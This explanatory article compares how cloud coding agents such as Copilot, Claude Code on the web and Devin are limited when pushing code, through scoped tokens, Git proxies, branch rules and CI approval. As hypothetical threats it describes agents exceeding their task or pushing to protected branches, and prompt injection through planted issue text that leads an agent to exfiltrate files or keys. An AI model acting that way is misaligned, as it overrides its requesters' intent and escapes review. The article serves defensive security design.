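# Built-in repository permission limits on cloud coding agents

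## How an agent's code reaches a repository and what can go wrong

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that takes a description of a bug or a wanted feature, works on it unattended on a remote machine, and proposes a change to the project's code. Examples include GitHub Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, OpenAI Codex and Google Jules. Because nobody has to watch the agent while it works, its maker and the company that hosts the code restrict where it can put its changes, whether it can accept them itself, and whether automated systems can run them before a person approves. Several of these permission limits adapt rules that code hosts already had for people.

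### From request to merge

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that records every change to a set of files, who made it and when. A repository is a project's files and their full history, which consists of commits. To make a commit, a programmer chooses which changes to include and saves a snapshot, which GitHub's *About Git* compares to taking a photo. Commits can form parallel lines called branches. The default branch, usually named main, holds the accepted version of the code. A programmer can try something on a new branch without changing main.

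A code host such as GitHub or GitLab stores the shared copy of the repository. To work on it, a programmer clones it (downloads a complete copy, including its history), commits changes locally, and then pushes those commits (uploads them) to a branch on the host. Pushing requires write access, which the repository's owners grant. Merging adds the changes from one branch to another.

In an invented example, a company keeps its payments code in a GitHub repository whose main branch accepts a change only after one approving review. The repository also uses continuous integration (CI), a set of scripts, or workflows, that GitHub runs automatically on events such as a push. These workflows test new code and, once a change reaches main, install it on the company's servers. To install it, CI holds a deployment key, a secret that lets anyone who has it put software into production. Customers complain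 that partial refunds come out a cent short, and Ana, a developer with write access, decides to give the bug to an agent.

With Copilot, Ana describes the fault in an issue, which is a discussion thread in the repository, and assigns the issue to the agent, which makes her the requester. According to GitHub's launch post, the agent boots a virtual machine, clones the repository and searches it for the relevant code. The machine is temporary, and a session can last at most 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* as of September 2026. The agent corrects the rounding, adds a test, runs the existing tests and commits. Then it pushes to an agent branch, which exists only for this task, and leaves main unchanged. Copilot's agent branches start with `copilot/`, so Ana might see one named `copilot/fix-refund-rounding`.

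The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another. It has a page where people can read the changed lines, comment, and see the results of automated checks. Copilot opens its pull request as a draft. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it ready for review.

Whether the agent opens a pull request without a further decision depends on where the task began. Since March 2026, the agent has been able to work on a branch without opening a pull request, as GitHub announced in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). But according to GitHub's September 2026 overview, a task from an outside tracker such as Jira or Linear can only end in a pull request. Microsoft's training unit *Agent execution limits and protections* therefore overgeneralises when it tells learners that the agent never creates a pull request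 automatically.

The payments repository would run its CI tests on a colleague's pull request straight away, but by default it runs them on Copilot's only after someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Ana can do this herself once she has read the change. She cannot supply the approval that main requires, because the requester's approval does not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* as of September 2026. So a colleague reads the change, approves it, and merges it. CI then deploys the new version, which gives customers their cent.

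Whether the approval comes from a colleague now depends partly on settings. Administrators can let Copilot's separate code review feature submit an approval that counts toward the requirement. GitHub introduced this option, which is off by default, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (November 2026) describes a product that can take a change from pull request to merged code with no person involved, provided that the team has written a policy allowing it and turned on GitHub's auto-merge. The payments repository uses neither the Copilot option nor Claude Ship.

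### Four threats

The plainest danger is that an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its task without anyone intending harm. This can happen when it edits or pushes code. Ana's agent might fix the refunds by rounding every amount up, tidy the nearby settlement code without being asked, or, if it could, push straight to main and trigger a deployment. GitHub's page on the agent's risks, as of June 2026, lists checks that Copilot runs on its own code by default: a scan for security flaws, a lookup of newly added third-party packages in a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, a search for passwords and keys left in the code, and a review by Copilot code review. The scans look for known types of security problem, so tests and reviewers have to catch errors such as a refund that is now a cent too high.

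An outsider can attack earlier, when the agent reads its task. In this attack, called prompt injection, the outsider puts text in material the agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. Suppose the payments repository is public and a stranger files the issue about refunds, with an instruction in the description to copy the configuration files to an outside address. Ana skims the issue, recognises the bug and assigns it to the agent. GitHub's June 2026 page describes two filters against this. Copilot never receives comments from people without write access, and GitHub strips hidden characters and text such as HTML comments, which Ana could not have seen on the web page. But the second filter, as GitHub describes it, works on hidden text, so a visible instruction stays in the issue, and Ana's own reading is the main thing that might keep it from the model. If it gets through,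 the damage depends on what the agent can do, including which internet addresses it can reach.

The insider threat arises at the review step. GitHub does not let people approve pull requests they opened themselves, so a rule requiring one approval means two people must have seen the change. When Ana asks Copilot for a change, however, Copilot is the author of the commits and Ana is listed only as co-author. If GitHub considered only the author, Ana could have the agent write any change she liked and then meet the approval requirement herself. She might do this without malice, just to get a fix out quickly. Not counting the requester's approval closes this gap. GitHub also signs the agent's commits and links each one to a session log, which helps an investigator afterwards but would not have prevented the merge.

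Code can also gain privileges when CI runs it. The agent's temporary machine has no deployment key for new code to misuse, but in CI the same code may have access to one, depending on how the company has set up its workflows. One added line in a test file could send the key elsewhere, and an altered workflow could start a deployment. Neither requires a merge, because tests normally run while the pull request is still open, possibly before a colleague has reviewed the code. This is why GitHub has an approval button and advises looking especially hard at changes in `.github/workflows/`, the folder that holds the workflow scripts. GitHub compared Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), which announced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval step. Skipping it gives faster test results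 but removes a safeguard, and GitHub left approval on by default.

Real attacks could combine these. Without write access, the stranger might write a sentence instructing the agent to alter a test. The altered test would do nothing until CI ran it with access to the key.

### A limit and an instruction

Ana might try to prevent some of this with written instructions. Coding agents read standing instructions from files in the repository, so she could add "never push to main, never edit the workflows". For Claude Code, the file is usually CLAUDE.md. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude treats the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently, according to Anthropic, but it recommends using a hook to block an action whatever Claude decides. A hook is a small program that runs before the agent's tool does and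 can stop it.

If the model attempts a forbidden action because it misread the task or followed planted text, an enforced limit stops it but an instruction does not. Software other than the model enforces the limit, so the model's reasons for trying make no difference. Instructions are still worth writing, since most of an agent's mistakes are probably not determined attempts to get around a restriction. They help much less against prompt injection, where the attacker's aim is to change what the model decides.

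Some recent features combine enforcement by software with a model's judgment. On 26 October 2026 GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot's command-line tool, its app and the editor Visual Studio Code (the announcement does not include the cloud agent). When Copilot asks to run a command or open a web address, a language model judges the request, and clearly safe ones go ahead without the user. Copilot can't simply bypass this check, but the model can misjudge. Claude Ship's approvals are similar, since a model reads a policy in ordinary English and its approval then feeds into GitHub's merge rules. It seems best to count such features as enforced but fallible, and to ask about each one what happens when the judging model is wrong.

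### The four enforcement points

Enforcing a limit requires a component that blocks forbidden actions. It can sit in any of four places: the agent's tools, a proxy, the credential or the code host. Suppose Ana's agent, by mistake or because it was misled, tries to push its fix directly to main.

An agent's tools may give it no way to make a forbidden change to a repository. As of June 2026, GitHub gives Copilot only a simple push operation and does not let it run `git push` or other Git commands directly. Claude Code's hooks are also a tool-level restriction. Such restrictions cover only the tools they apply to, but a coding agent also runs programs, including its own tests. If a test script contains a Git command, a later safeguard has to block it.

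A proxy is a relay between the agent's machine and the code host. If all traffic to the host has to go through it, the proxy can drop any push whose destination is not the agent branch, no matter which program on the machine sent it.

The code host also requires a credential with every push, typically a token, a long string that works like a password. A scoped credential is valid only for stated repositories, actions and time. In TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*, published the week of the launch, GitHub's chief product officer Mario Rodriguez said that Copilot gets tokens scoped to the repository it is working in. So a misled agent in the payments repository cannot use its token on the company's other projects. However, a token for a whole repository doesn't by itself restrict the agent to branches other than main.

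GitHub, the code host, compares the attempted change with the rules on main, finds no approving review, and returns an error like "Protected branch update failed". It does this no matter who wrote the code or how. In a post promoting its own product, GitLab says it likewise enforces required checks and approvals whether a coding agent or a person wrote the change.

The host's rules still have two weaknesses. First, they exist only where an administrator has set them up. If the payments repository had none on main, only the agent maker's own limits would protect that branch. Second, they exempt administrators by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, which matters if an agent ever works with an administrator's credential.

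GitHub had most of this in place from the start. GitHub (2025) announced the agent on 19 May 2025 as a public preview under its earlier name, Copilot coding agent. In the launch post, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote that by default the agent could push only to branches it had created and could reach only a list of trusted internet destinations. The requester could not approve the resulting pull request, and workflows would not run without a person's approval. Existing branch protections also applied. Dohmke did not say outright that the agent could not merge its own pull request, but he promised that its work would be reviewed before going to production. GitHub now states on its June 2026 page that Copilot cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own drafts as ready for review.

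## Whose permissions the agent uses and who may instruct it

Every push to GitHub uses a credential that belongs to an account. When an agent pushes Ana's refund fix, that account may be one that exists only for the agent, as with Copilot, or Ana's own, as with Claude Code on the web and Mistral's coding agent, Vibe. The choice of account affects which repositories the agent can reach, whose name appears on its work, and who may approve the pull request.

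### The bot's account or the requester's

Most agents connect to GitHub through a GitHub App, a program that its maker registers with GitHub and an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The app has stated permissions, such as changing files or opening pull requests. It can act as itself with an installation token, in which case its pull requests come from a bot account, or for one person with a user token, once that person has authorised it. GitHub requires each member of an organisation to give this authorisation separately.

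According to GitHub, a user token carries only the permissions that both the user and the app have, and it works only on repositories that both can access. Suppose a company has installed an agent's app on its payments and website repositories, with permission to write to both. Ana can write to payments and to a third repository, settlement, but she can only read website. A token issued for her lets the agent write to payments but only read website. It doesn't give the agent access to settlement, because the company never installed the app there.

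These tokens expire after eight hours by default, but the app also receives a refresh token, valid for six months, that it can use to get new ones. An app can further restrict a token to a single repository by including the repository's ID number in its request. GitHub ignores this parameter if the user or the app has no access to that repository, so a mistyped number presumably produces a token without the extra restriction.

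Vibe follows this design closely. It clones, commits, pushes and opens pull requests with the user's token, and where the user's permissions differ from the app's, "the narrower of the two wins", according to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* (undated). The user appears as the author of the pull request and normally of the commits. Mistral uses the installation token only for actions the app performs as a bot.

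The main advantage of using the requester's account is that the agent can't do anything for Ana that she couldn't do herself. A bot account doesn't guarantee this, because its permissions come from the organisation and stay the same whoever asks. Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration* (as of November 2026) states that the company's agent, Devin, uses permissions granted at organisation level, not those of the person running the session. If Devin can write to the website repository and Ana can only read it, she might be able to change it by asking Devin. GitHub closes this gap for Copilot by separately checking the requester, who must have write access to a repository to set Copilot to work in it.

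If the agent uses a bot account, reviewers can see that an agent opened the pull request, and the company can revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone's personal access. The bot also lacks the privileges a person may have for other duties, such as an administrator's exemption from branch rules.

Other software can also treat an agent's actions as Ana's when the agent acts under her name. Claude Code on the web has an optional auto-fix feature that watches a pull request and responds to failed checks and review comments. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation says that Claude's replies appear under the user's name, labeled as written by Claude Code. These replies can trigger automation that some companies run when someone comments on a pull request, for instance to change their servers through Atlantis or Terraform Cloud. Anthropic advises users to check for such automation before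 turning auto-fix on, and to consider leaving it off where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

Anthropic uses the bot design in another product, Claude Tag, an agent for Slack channels that opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, written while the product was in public beta, neither an administrator's settings nor a customer's own token can change this identity's permissions over CI workflows. The bot design makes sense for a shared channel, where several people may contribute to one request and it's unclear whose account Claude should use.

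### How Anthropic's Git proxy works

Ana's GitHub token is worth stealing, and a cloud agent runs programs that nobody has checked, including packages it downloaded a minute ago. Anthropic therefore keeps the token out of the agent's virtual machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described the mechanism when Claude Code on the web launched, and Anthropic gives more detail in its documentation as of November 2026. A push goes through five steps:

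1. Claude runs Git in the virtual machine. The Git program there holds a scoped credential, which Anthropic built for use with its proxy.
2. The push goes to the proxy, outside the machine, and the proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy inspects the push itself, including the repository it is meant for. It rejects branch deletions and tags, though by November 2026 it no longer limited which branches a push could update.
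4. If the push passes, the proxy swaps the scoped credential for the user's real token, which Anthropic stores encrypted on its own servers, and forwards the request.
5. GitHub receives a push with Ana's credential and applies the repository's rules to it.

A malicious package that copied every file on the machine would get the scoped credential but not Ana's token. It could still try to push code through the proxy while the session lasted. The proxy therefore protects the token better against theft than against misuse, and a misled agent in the payments repository can do whatever steps 3 and 5 allow.

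Agents also send GitHub requests other than pushes, for example to read an issue or open a pull request. Commands that look for a token in the usual place find the placeholder `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real credential when it forwards the request. It does this only for repositories attached to the session, so the agent has less access than the user token alone would give it. Requests about any other repository get a 403 ("forbidden") error, even if Ana could open that repository in her browser. The proxy also refuses downloads of an unattached repository's source archive, even if the repository is public, although the agent can still get individual files from public repositories by another route.

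Anthropic's proxy rejects every request to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, whatever token comes with the request. All GraphQL requests go to the same address, and the body of each one specifies what to read or change. In the other interface, REST, the address of anything in a repository contains the repository's name. Common commands in GitHub's command-line tool, such as `gh pr` and `gh issue`, fail because they use GraphQL, so Claude has to make the equivalent REST request. Claude can't use features that exist only in GraphQL, such as the current version of GitHub's project boards.

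The difference in addresses is a likely reason for the refusal, since a proxy can read the repository's name from a REST address but has to interpret a GraphQL query to learn what it touches. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* (2026) includes rules for filtering GraphQL requests. It is a tutorial for OpenShell, a system in which the operator writes the proxy's rules. By default, OpenShell's proxy blocks all writes to GitHub, again regardless of the token. The tutorial's sample policy opens REST access to one repository and filters GraphQL requests by operation. It allows all reads and a few changes, such as adding a comment, but blocks deleting a repository or editing its branch protection. The sample doesn't restrict GraphQL reads by repository, however, so an agent whose token covers several repositories could probably read the others that way. Anthropic's blanket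 refusal prevents this but is less convenient.

Copilot's restriction applies earlier than Claude's. Claude has the whole Git program, and the proxy filters what leaves the machine, whereas Copilot has only the simple push operation that GitHub gives it. Copilot's approach leaves fewer operations that a filter could wrongly allow or block, but it is less flexible. Claude can, for example, rebase a branch on request, replaying the branch's commits on top of newer code to resolve a conflict.

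Cursor, another maker of coding agents, has put an installation token inside the agent's machine. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions*, this token cannot write to issues or pull requests, although the app itself can. An attacker who got into the machine could steal the token but would not gain all of the app's permissions.

Anthropic's protection also has limits. A company that runs Claude's sessions on its own servers supplies its own Git credentials unless it opts in to the proxy. If Ana adds her own GitHub token to the session's settings, the commands Claude runs can read it.

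### Which identity Codex, Jules, Cursor and Devin use

OpenAI's Codex probably works under the requester's account, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Codex web* tells users to connect their GitHub account so that Codex can work in their repositories and create pull requests, but that doesn't establish whose name the pull requests carry. Two other observations fit this reading but don't prove it. When the programmer Simon Willison counted agents' pull requests on GitHub, he could find Copilot's and Jules's by searching for the bots that had opened them, but for Codex he had to search for a label and for a web address in the description. In the OpenAI forum thread *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a user with a dataset of agent commits reported that those associated with Codex had no attribution to it.

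Jules, by contrast, has a bot account, which is the sole author of its commits by default. In February 2026, Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) introduced two other options. In one, Jules and the user share authorship. In the other, Jules commits under the user's identity, and the user is the sole author. Google said it added these options because work people had initiated was missing from their GitHub contribution graphs. Each user chooses one option for all repositories, so whether a reviewer can recognise Jules's commits by their author depends on a colleague's personal settings.

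With Cursor, the pull request and the commits can carry different names. Cursor replied in the thread *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user* that the pull request comes from the user if they have linked a personal GitHub account, and otherwise from `cursor[bot]`. The customer had expected his own name because Cursor's documentation said it would be used, and Cursor conceded that the wording was misleading. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network* (undated), the commits' author on GitHub is always "Cursor Agent", with the requester as co-author when Cursor can identify them.

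As of November 2026, Cognition lets administrators choose whether Devin opens pull requests as itself or as the user, with a fallback to Devin when the user hasn't linked a GitHub account. Under a stricter option, "User only", the attempt fails if there is no linked account, though automations still fall back to Devin. Another setting lets the pull request come from anyone who took part in the session, not only the person who started it. None of these settings changes the organisation-level permissions Devin works with, so a pull request can carry a user's name even though Devin reached the repository through access that the user doesn't have.

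### Who may instruct the agent

Users can start Copilot by assigning it an issue or a security alert, by mentioning `@copilot` on an existing pull request, or in other ways that GitHub lists. On a pull request, it responds only to people with write access, and only while the pull request is open, as GitHub confirmed in November 2026. Since August 2025, it has required an explicit mention so that reviewers can discuss the code without Copilot taking their remarks as commands. GitHub announced that change in *Copilot coding agent* after users had complained.

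Write access is a sensible threshold because anyone who has it could push the same code without the agent, so directing Copilot gives them little extra power as long as the review rules hold. The filter on comments goes further than the rule on who can start a task, because Copilot doesn't receive comments from people without write access even as background. If a customer without write access explains in a comment how to reproduce the refund bug, Ana has to repeat the explanation herself before Copilot can use it.

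Similarly, a comment beginning with `/devin` starts a Devin session only if the commenter has write access and has linked a GitHub account to a suitable Devin account. Once a session is working on a pull request, Devin responds to comments there automatically. The "Require session access for PR comments" setting forwards only comments from people who have access to that session. Claude's auto-fix leaves more to the model's judgment. When a reviewer comments, Claude makes the change if it is confident of the fix, and asks the user first if the comment is ambiguous or concerns something architecturally significant.

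The harder case is an issue that an outsider wrote and a maintainer assigns, like the stranger's report of the refund bug. GitHub's filters remove his comments and any hidden text, but not a visible instruction in the description. The write-access check doesn't stop it either, because it applies to Ana, who assigned the issue. If she quotes one of his comments in her own, Copilot sees that too, because she has write access.

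An outsider's issue description probably reaches the model. GitHub doesn't say so explicitly, but its filter for HTML comments in issues would have little purpose otherwise. In effect, GitHub treats Ana's assignment as her endorsement of everything visible in the issue. That is fair if she has read all of it, and the filter helps by bringing what the model receives closer to what she sees. But the visible text may include a 400-line error log, which hardly anyone would read to the end. Ana would be safer writing a new issue in her own words and assigning that.

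This endorsement is looser when a session starts from a chat. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* describes how a user can start a session from a Microsoft Teams conversation, which Copilot then uses as context. Some of the messages may come from colleagues who have no write access to the repository.

If a planted sentence gets through, the harm it can do depends partly on whose permissions the agent uses. Suppose the sentence is an instruction to copy code from the settlement repository into the refund fix, where the public could read it. Copilot's token covers only the payments repository, so it wouldn't give the agent access to settlement. An agent with Ana's user token could copy the code if the company had also installed the app on settlement and the token wasn't limited to one repository. On Anthropic's machines, the proxy would block the request unless Ana had attached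 settlement to the session.

### Attribution, signatures and logs

A Git commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it, and they are often the same person. The commit message can end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed format. GitHub uses the `Co-authored-by` trailer to display additional authors. Whoever creates the commit can fill in all of these freely. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, and GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on a commit whose signature it can match to the committer.

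Copilot has signed all its commits since 3 April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, it couldn't work in repositories that required signed commits. Cursor also signs its commits automatically, using a key held in dedicated security hardware, and they meet the same requirement.

Devin needs more preparation, because the company has to create a signing key, store it among Devin's secrets and load it at the start of every session. Even then, GitHub shows the badge only when Devin is the committer, because it compares the signature with the committer's email address. If the company chooses a mode that makes Ana the committer, her address won't match the shared key, and GitHub marks the commit "Unverified" although the signature is valid. The only evidence for Codex is a customer's complaint in the forum thread *Codex Web creates empty branches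 in repositories with required signed commits*. In the customer's tests, Codex created the branch on GitHub but the commit never reached it, even after the customer had set up signing.

A signature shows that a commit came from the key holder and hasn't been altered since, but not that its message is true. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted* describes a known bug in which the model copies another person's `Co-authored-by` line from the project's history. Cursor's program then detects an existing co-author and doesn't correct the line. GitHub could show such a commit as verified even though it credits a colleague who didn't contribute to it.

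Session links also help investigators trace an agent's work. Like Copilot, Claude links its commits to the session that produced them, in a `Claude-Session` line. It also puts the link in its pull request descriptions. Users can remove both links by changing the `attribution.sessionUrl` setting. Because Claude works with the requester's credential, this removes one of the clearest signs that an agent did the work.

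GitHub also keeps records that don't depend on the commit message. For Copilot, administrators can check the audit log, GitHub's record of who did what in an organisation. When an app acts through a user token, GitHub shows the person's picture with the app's badge over it, for example beside a comment. If the action is also recorded in the audit log, the entry lists the person as the actor but gives the type of access as "GitHub App user-to-server token". An administrator who finds an unexpected change under Ana's name can therefore check whether an app made the request on her behalf.

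## Which branches the agent may push to

Ana's agent only has to push to one branch to fix the refund bug, but it could damage several others in the payments repository. Ben, a colleague, is halfway through a new feature on `ben/instant-payouts`. The company maintains an older version on `release/4` for customers who haven't upgraded. It also marks each published version with a tag such as `v4.2`, which is a fixed label for one commit.

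Git branches and tags are both refs, which are names that point to commits. A push is a request to the code host to create a ref, point it at a different commit, or delete it. A limit on pushing therefore has to cover the operation as well as the ref's name. If a proxy checked only the name, an agent could delete the branch it was supposed to update.

### Three rules of different strength

A single-branch rule lets the agent push only to one named branch, which its maker or the requester chooses for the task. A prefix rule is looser and allows any branch whose name begins with a given text. As of June 2026, Claude's scheduled runs could by default push only to branches beginning with `claude/`, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*. A credential rule is the loosest. It lets the agent push to any branch its credential can reach, limited only by the account's permissions and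 any rules administrators have set on the code host.

Suppose main requires one approving review, as before, and the repository has no other rules. Ana's agent works on `agent/fix-refund-rounding` while a second agent works on `agent/currency-list`. If Ana has ordinary write access and her agent uses her credential, the rules have these results:

| Attempted push | Single-branch rule | Prefix rule (`agent/`) | Credential rule |
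| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Update `agent/fix-refund-rounding` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Update `agent/currency-list` | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Update `ben/instant-payouts` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Update `release/4` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Update main | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked by GitHub, because nobody has approved the change |
| Create the tag `v4.3` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
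| Delete `ben/instant-payouts` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The prefix rule stops agents from pushing to people's branches but not to each other's. A confused or misled agent could change the currency list that another session is working on, and whoever requested that work would find commits they didn't ask for.

If an agent could push to Ben's branch, he could lose work, because a force push can replace existing commits. He probably has a copy on his own computer, so he would notice and recover. An ordinary push only adds commits, but it might do more harm. If Ben pulled in the agent's commit without looking closely, his next pull request would include it, and his reviewer would read it as Ben's work.

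Customers run the code on `release/4`, but teams often protect `main` and forget the older branches. Many projects also set up CI to publish a new version whenever a tag is created. In those projects, an agent that can create a tag can make a release without opening a pull request.

The strictest rule also has a drawback, because some fixes need more than one branch. If the refund bug also affects version 4, the fix needs a second branch, based on `release/4`, with its own pull request. An agent under a prefix rule could create `agent/fix-refund-rounding-v4` in the same session, but under a single-branch rule Ana would have to start another task. That seems a minor inconvenience for a payments company, but it would annoy a team that asks its agents for many related changes at once.

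### Copilot's rule and its exception

As of June 2026, GitHub lets Copilot push to only one branch per task. If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, Copilot gets write access to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch for Copilot to push to, with a name that starts with `copilot/`.

The prefix doesn't give Copilot access to other branches that carry it, so two Copilot tasks in the payments repository can't overwrite each other's work. GitHub doesn't discuss tags or deletions separately, but a tag is not a branch, and the only branch Copilot might be able to delete is the one it is working on.

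When someone asks `@copilot` for a fix in a pull request comment, Copilot can push to that pull request's branch even if it didn't create the branch. This is an exception to the rule as people sometimes summarise it, "Copilot can push only to branches it created", which is close to how Dohmke described it at launch. Suppose Ben opens a pull request from `ben/instant-payouts` and a test fails. If Ana comments asking `@copilot` to fix it, Copilot pushes its commit straight to Ben's branch, though Ben may not have asked for any help. This gives Ana no new power over Ben's work, since she already had write access to his branch. It also avoids the clumsy alternative of Copilot opening a second pull request into the first.

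The exception matters more when the pull request's branch is permanent. Suppose Ben opens a pull request to merge `release/4` into main, so that the new version gets the old one's fixes. If Ana mentions `@copilot` there, the rule as GitHub states it lets Copilot push to `release/4` itself, which holds the code that version 4 customers run. Copilot is subject to the repository's branch protections, so a rule requiring a review on `release/4` would block the push, but the payments repository has no such rule. Ben could avoid the problem by copying `release/4` to a temporary branch and opening the pull request from that.

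Automation that identifies Copilot's work by branch name can also miss commits Copilot makes on other branches. If a CI workflow withholds the deployment key only from branches that start with `copilot/`, it will treat Copilot's commit on `ben/instant-payouts` like one of Ben's. The commit's author is a better indicator of whether the work is Copilot's.

### How Anthropic's limit changed in 2026

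Claude Code on the web launched with a single-branch rule. In its launch post of 20 October 2025, Anthropic said the proxy checked, for example, that a push went only to "the configured branch". A week later, Anthropic's *How we approach security* gave the limit as "the current working branch". As of 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed the same limit under "Push protection" and explained that cloning, fetching and pull request operations worked normally. On 24 August 2026, Anthropic still told customers that Claude could push only to the current working branch.

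By 22 November 2026, Anthropic had replaced this with a statement that, apart from refusing tags and branch deletions, the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic refers customers who want such a limit to GitHub's branch protection rules or their newer form, rulesets.

The documentation therefore changed between 24 August and 22 November. Anthropic's November pages don't give a date or reason for the change, and the proxy may have changed somewhat earlier or later than the text.

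Even the older wording, "current working branch", was ambiguous. If it meant whichever branch the machine was on, an agent with the whole Git program could have switched to main and pushed there. The launch post's phrase, "configured branch", suggests instead that the proxy compared each push with a branch name fixed outside the machine, which would be a much stronger check.

Claude can push whatever its credential allows, except tags and deletions. It can't delete `ben/instant-payouts`, but it may be able to overwrite Ben's commits with a force push, which would be about as bad for him as losing the branch. Anthropic doesn't list force pushes among those the proxy rejects. The proxy presumably has to allow them, because Claude can rebase a branch on request, and pushing a rebased branch means replacing its old commits.

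In ordinary use, Ana may notice no difference. Anthropic says in its November quickstart that each task gets its own session and branch, and that Claude pushes this branch when it reaches a stopping point. The proxy used to block pushes to other branches, but now the limit depends on Claude continuing to work this way. If Claude followed a planted instruction to push to `release/4`, Anthropic's proxy would allow the push, and so would GitHub unless the company had protected that branch.

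Claude can also work on branches that people created. According to Anthropic, Ana can use auto-fix by pasting the address of any existing pull request into a session and telling Claude to look after it. Claude then pushes its fixes to that pull request. As with Copilot, the pull request could be Ben's.

The change is most serious when the requester is an administrator. Anthropic explains on its security page, as of 24 November 2026, that GitHub applies the repository's rules to the access the user connected, and that a rule this access can bypass doesn't block Claude's push. Suppose Ana is an administrator of the payments repository and nobody has changed GitHub's default exemption for administrators. In August, the proxy would have blocked a misled Claude from pushing to main. In November, the proxy passes the push on, GitHub accepts it despite the company's review rule because the credential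 is an administrator's, and CI deploys the code.

The credential's access also depends on how Ana connected GitHub. If she connected in her browser, Claude can work in a private repository only if someone has installed Anthropic's GitHub App there. If she used the `/web-setup` command, her sessions use the token from GitHub's command-line tool on her computer, and sessions she starts herself can access any repository that token can, even without the app. If the token lacks a permission called the `workflow` scope, GitHub can still reject pushes that change CI workflow files, whichever branch they are on.

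When a company runs sessions on its own servers, its operators configure what Claude can push. If a user uploads a repository to a session from GitLab, Bitbucket or another host, Claude can't push anything back to that repository.

### The maker's limits and the code host's

The main advantage of a limit enforced by the agent's maker is that it works from the first task, even in a repository where nobody has configured anything. Anthropic's old proxy check protected a two-person company that had no rules on its main branch and didn't know the check existed. Rules on the code host cover only the branches an administrator thought of. In the payments repository, they cover main but not `release/4`.

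The maker can also withdraw its limit. *Claude Code Cloud Architecture* (April 2026), a set of research notes for a software project, concluded that cloud sessions could not accidentally force-push to main even if the model "went rogue", because the proxy restricted them to one branch. This matched Anthropic's documentation at the time, but by November it was no longer true. If the project had no rule of its own on main, it lost the protection without changing anything, and it would have found out only by rereading the documentation or seeing an unwanted push. A rule on the code host normally stays in force until one of the company's own administrators changes it.

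A built-in limit applies only to the vendor's own agent. Copilot's single-branch rule doesn't restrict Claude, and Anthropic's proxy doesn't restrict another agent that Ana runs on her laptop, or a thief who has her GitHub token. GitHub's rule on main applies to all of them, and to Ana, unless the account they use is exempt.

This breadth makes the code host's rules awkward for feature branches. Claude pushes with Ana's credential, so a rule that blocked it from `ben/instant-payouts` would generally block Ana too, and she and Ben may want to work on the feature together. A rule that let her push only to `claude/` branches would stop her from doing most of her job. The maker's limit can be strict because it applies only to the agent. Anthropic's reference to GitHub's rules is therefore good advice for main, release branches and tags, which hardly anyone should change directly, but those rules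 don't conveniently replace what the proxy used to do for Ben. A bot account would make this easier, since the code host could distinguish the agent from the people it works for.

GitHub makes Copilot, hosts the repository, and applies both kinds of limit. It could still loosen the single-branch rule, as Anthropic did, but the company's review requirement on main would remain. It therefore seems sensible to protect every branch and tag that can reach customers as if the agent had no limit of its own, and to rely on the maker's limit only for branches where a mistake is easy to undo.

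### Limits attached to a token

A code host can also restrict one agent without restricting people by attaching the limits to the agent's credential. Code Storage, a Git hosting service, calls these limits ref policies. The program that starts an agent requests a token for the task and puts a list of rules in it. The rules apply only to requests that use that token, so they don't affect people who push with their own.

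Each rule has a pattern, which is either an exact ref or a prefix followed by `*`, and optionally some operations such as `no-push`. When a push arrives, Code Storage goes through the list in order and applies the first rule whose pattern matches. A rule with no operations lets the push through. To give the refund task a single-branch rule, the program would list two rules:

1. `agent/fix-refund-rounding`, with no operations
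2. `*`, with `no-push`

A push to the refund branch matches the first line and goes through. A push to main, `release/4` or the tag `v4.3` doesn't match it, so Code Storage checks the second line, which matches everything, and rejects the push. Changing the first pattern to `agent/*` would make this a prefix rule that allows pushes to any branch whose name starts with `agent/`.

The order and the last line are both essential. If the lines were reversed, `*` would match first and the agent couldn't push at all, which somebody would notice within minutes. Leaving out the `*` line is more dangerous. Code Storage allows a write when no rule matches, so the agent could push to every branch, and people might not notice because its work on the refund branch would go normally. A policy meant to protect only one branch can omit the line deliberately. Pierre Computer Company, which makes Code Storage,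 gives an example whose only rule is `no-push` on main. In the payments repository, a token with that policy could still update every other branch, including `release/4`.

The policies cover deletions and tags as well as ordinary updates. Under the rules Code Storage describes, the agent in the example could presumably delete its own branch, because the first line permits it without conditions. The program could add `no-force-push` to that line to stop the agent from replacing commits. Another operation, `verify-sig`, makes Code Storage check every new commit's signature against keys the organisation has registered.

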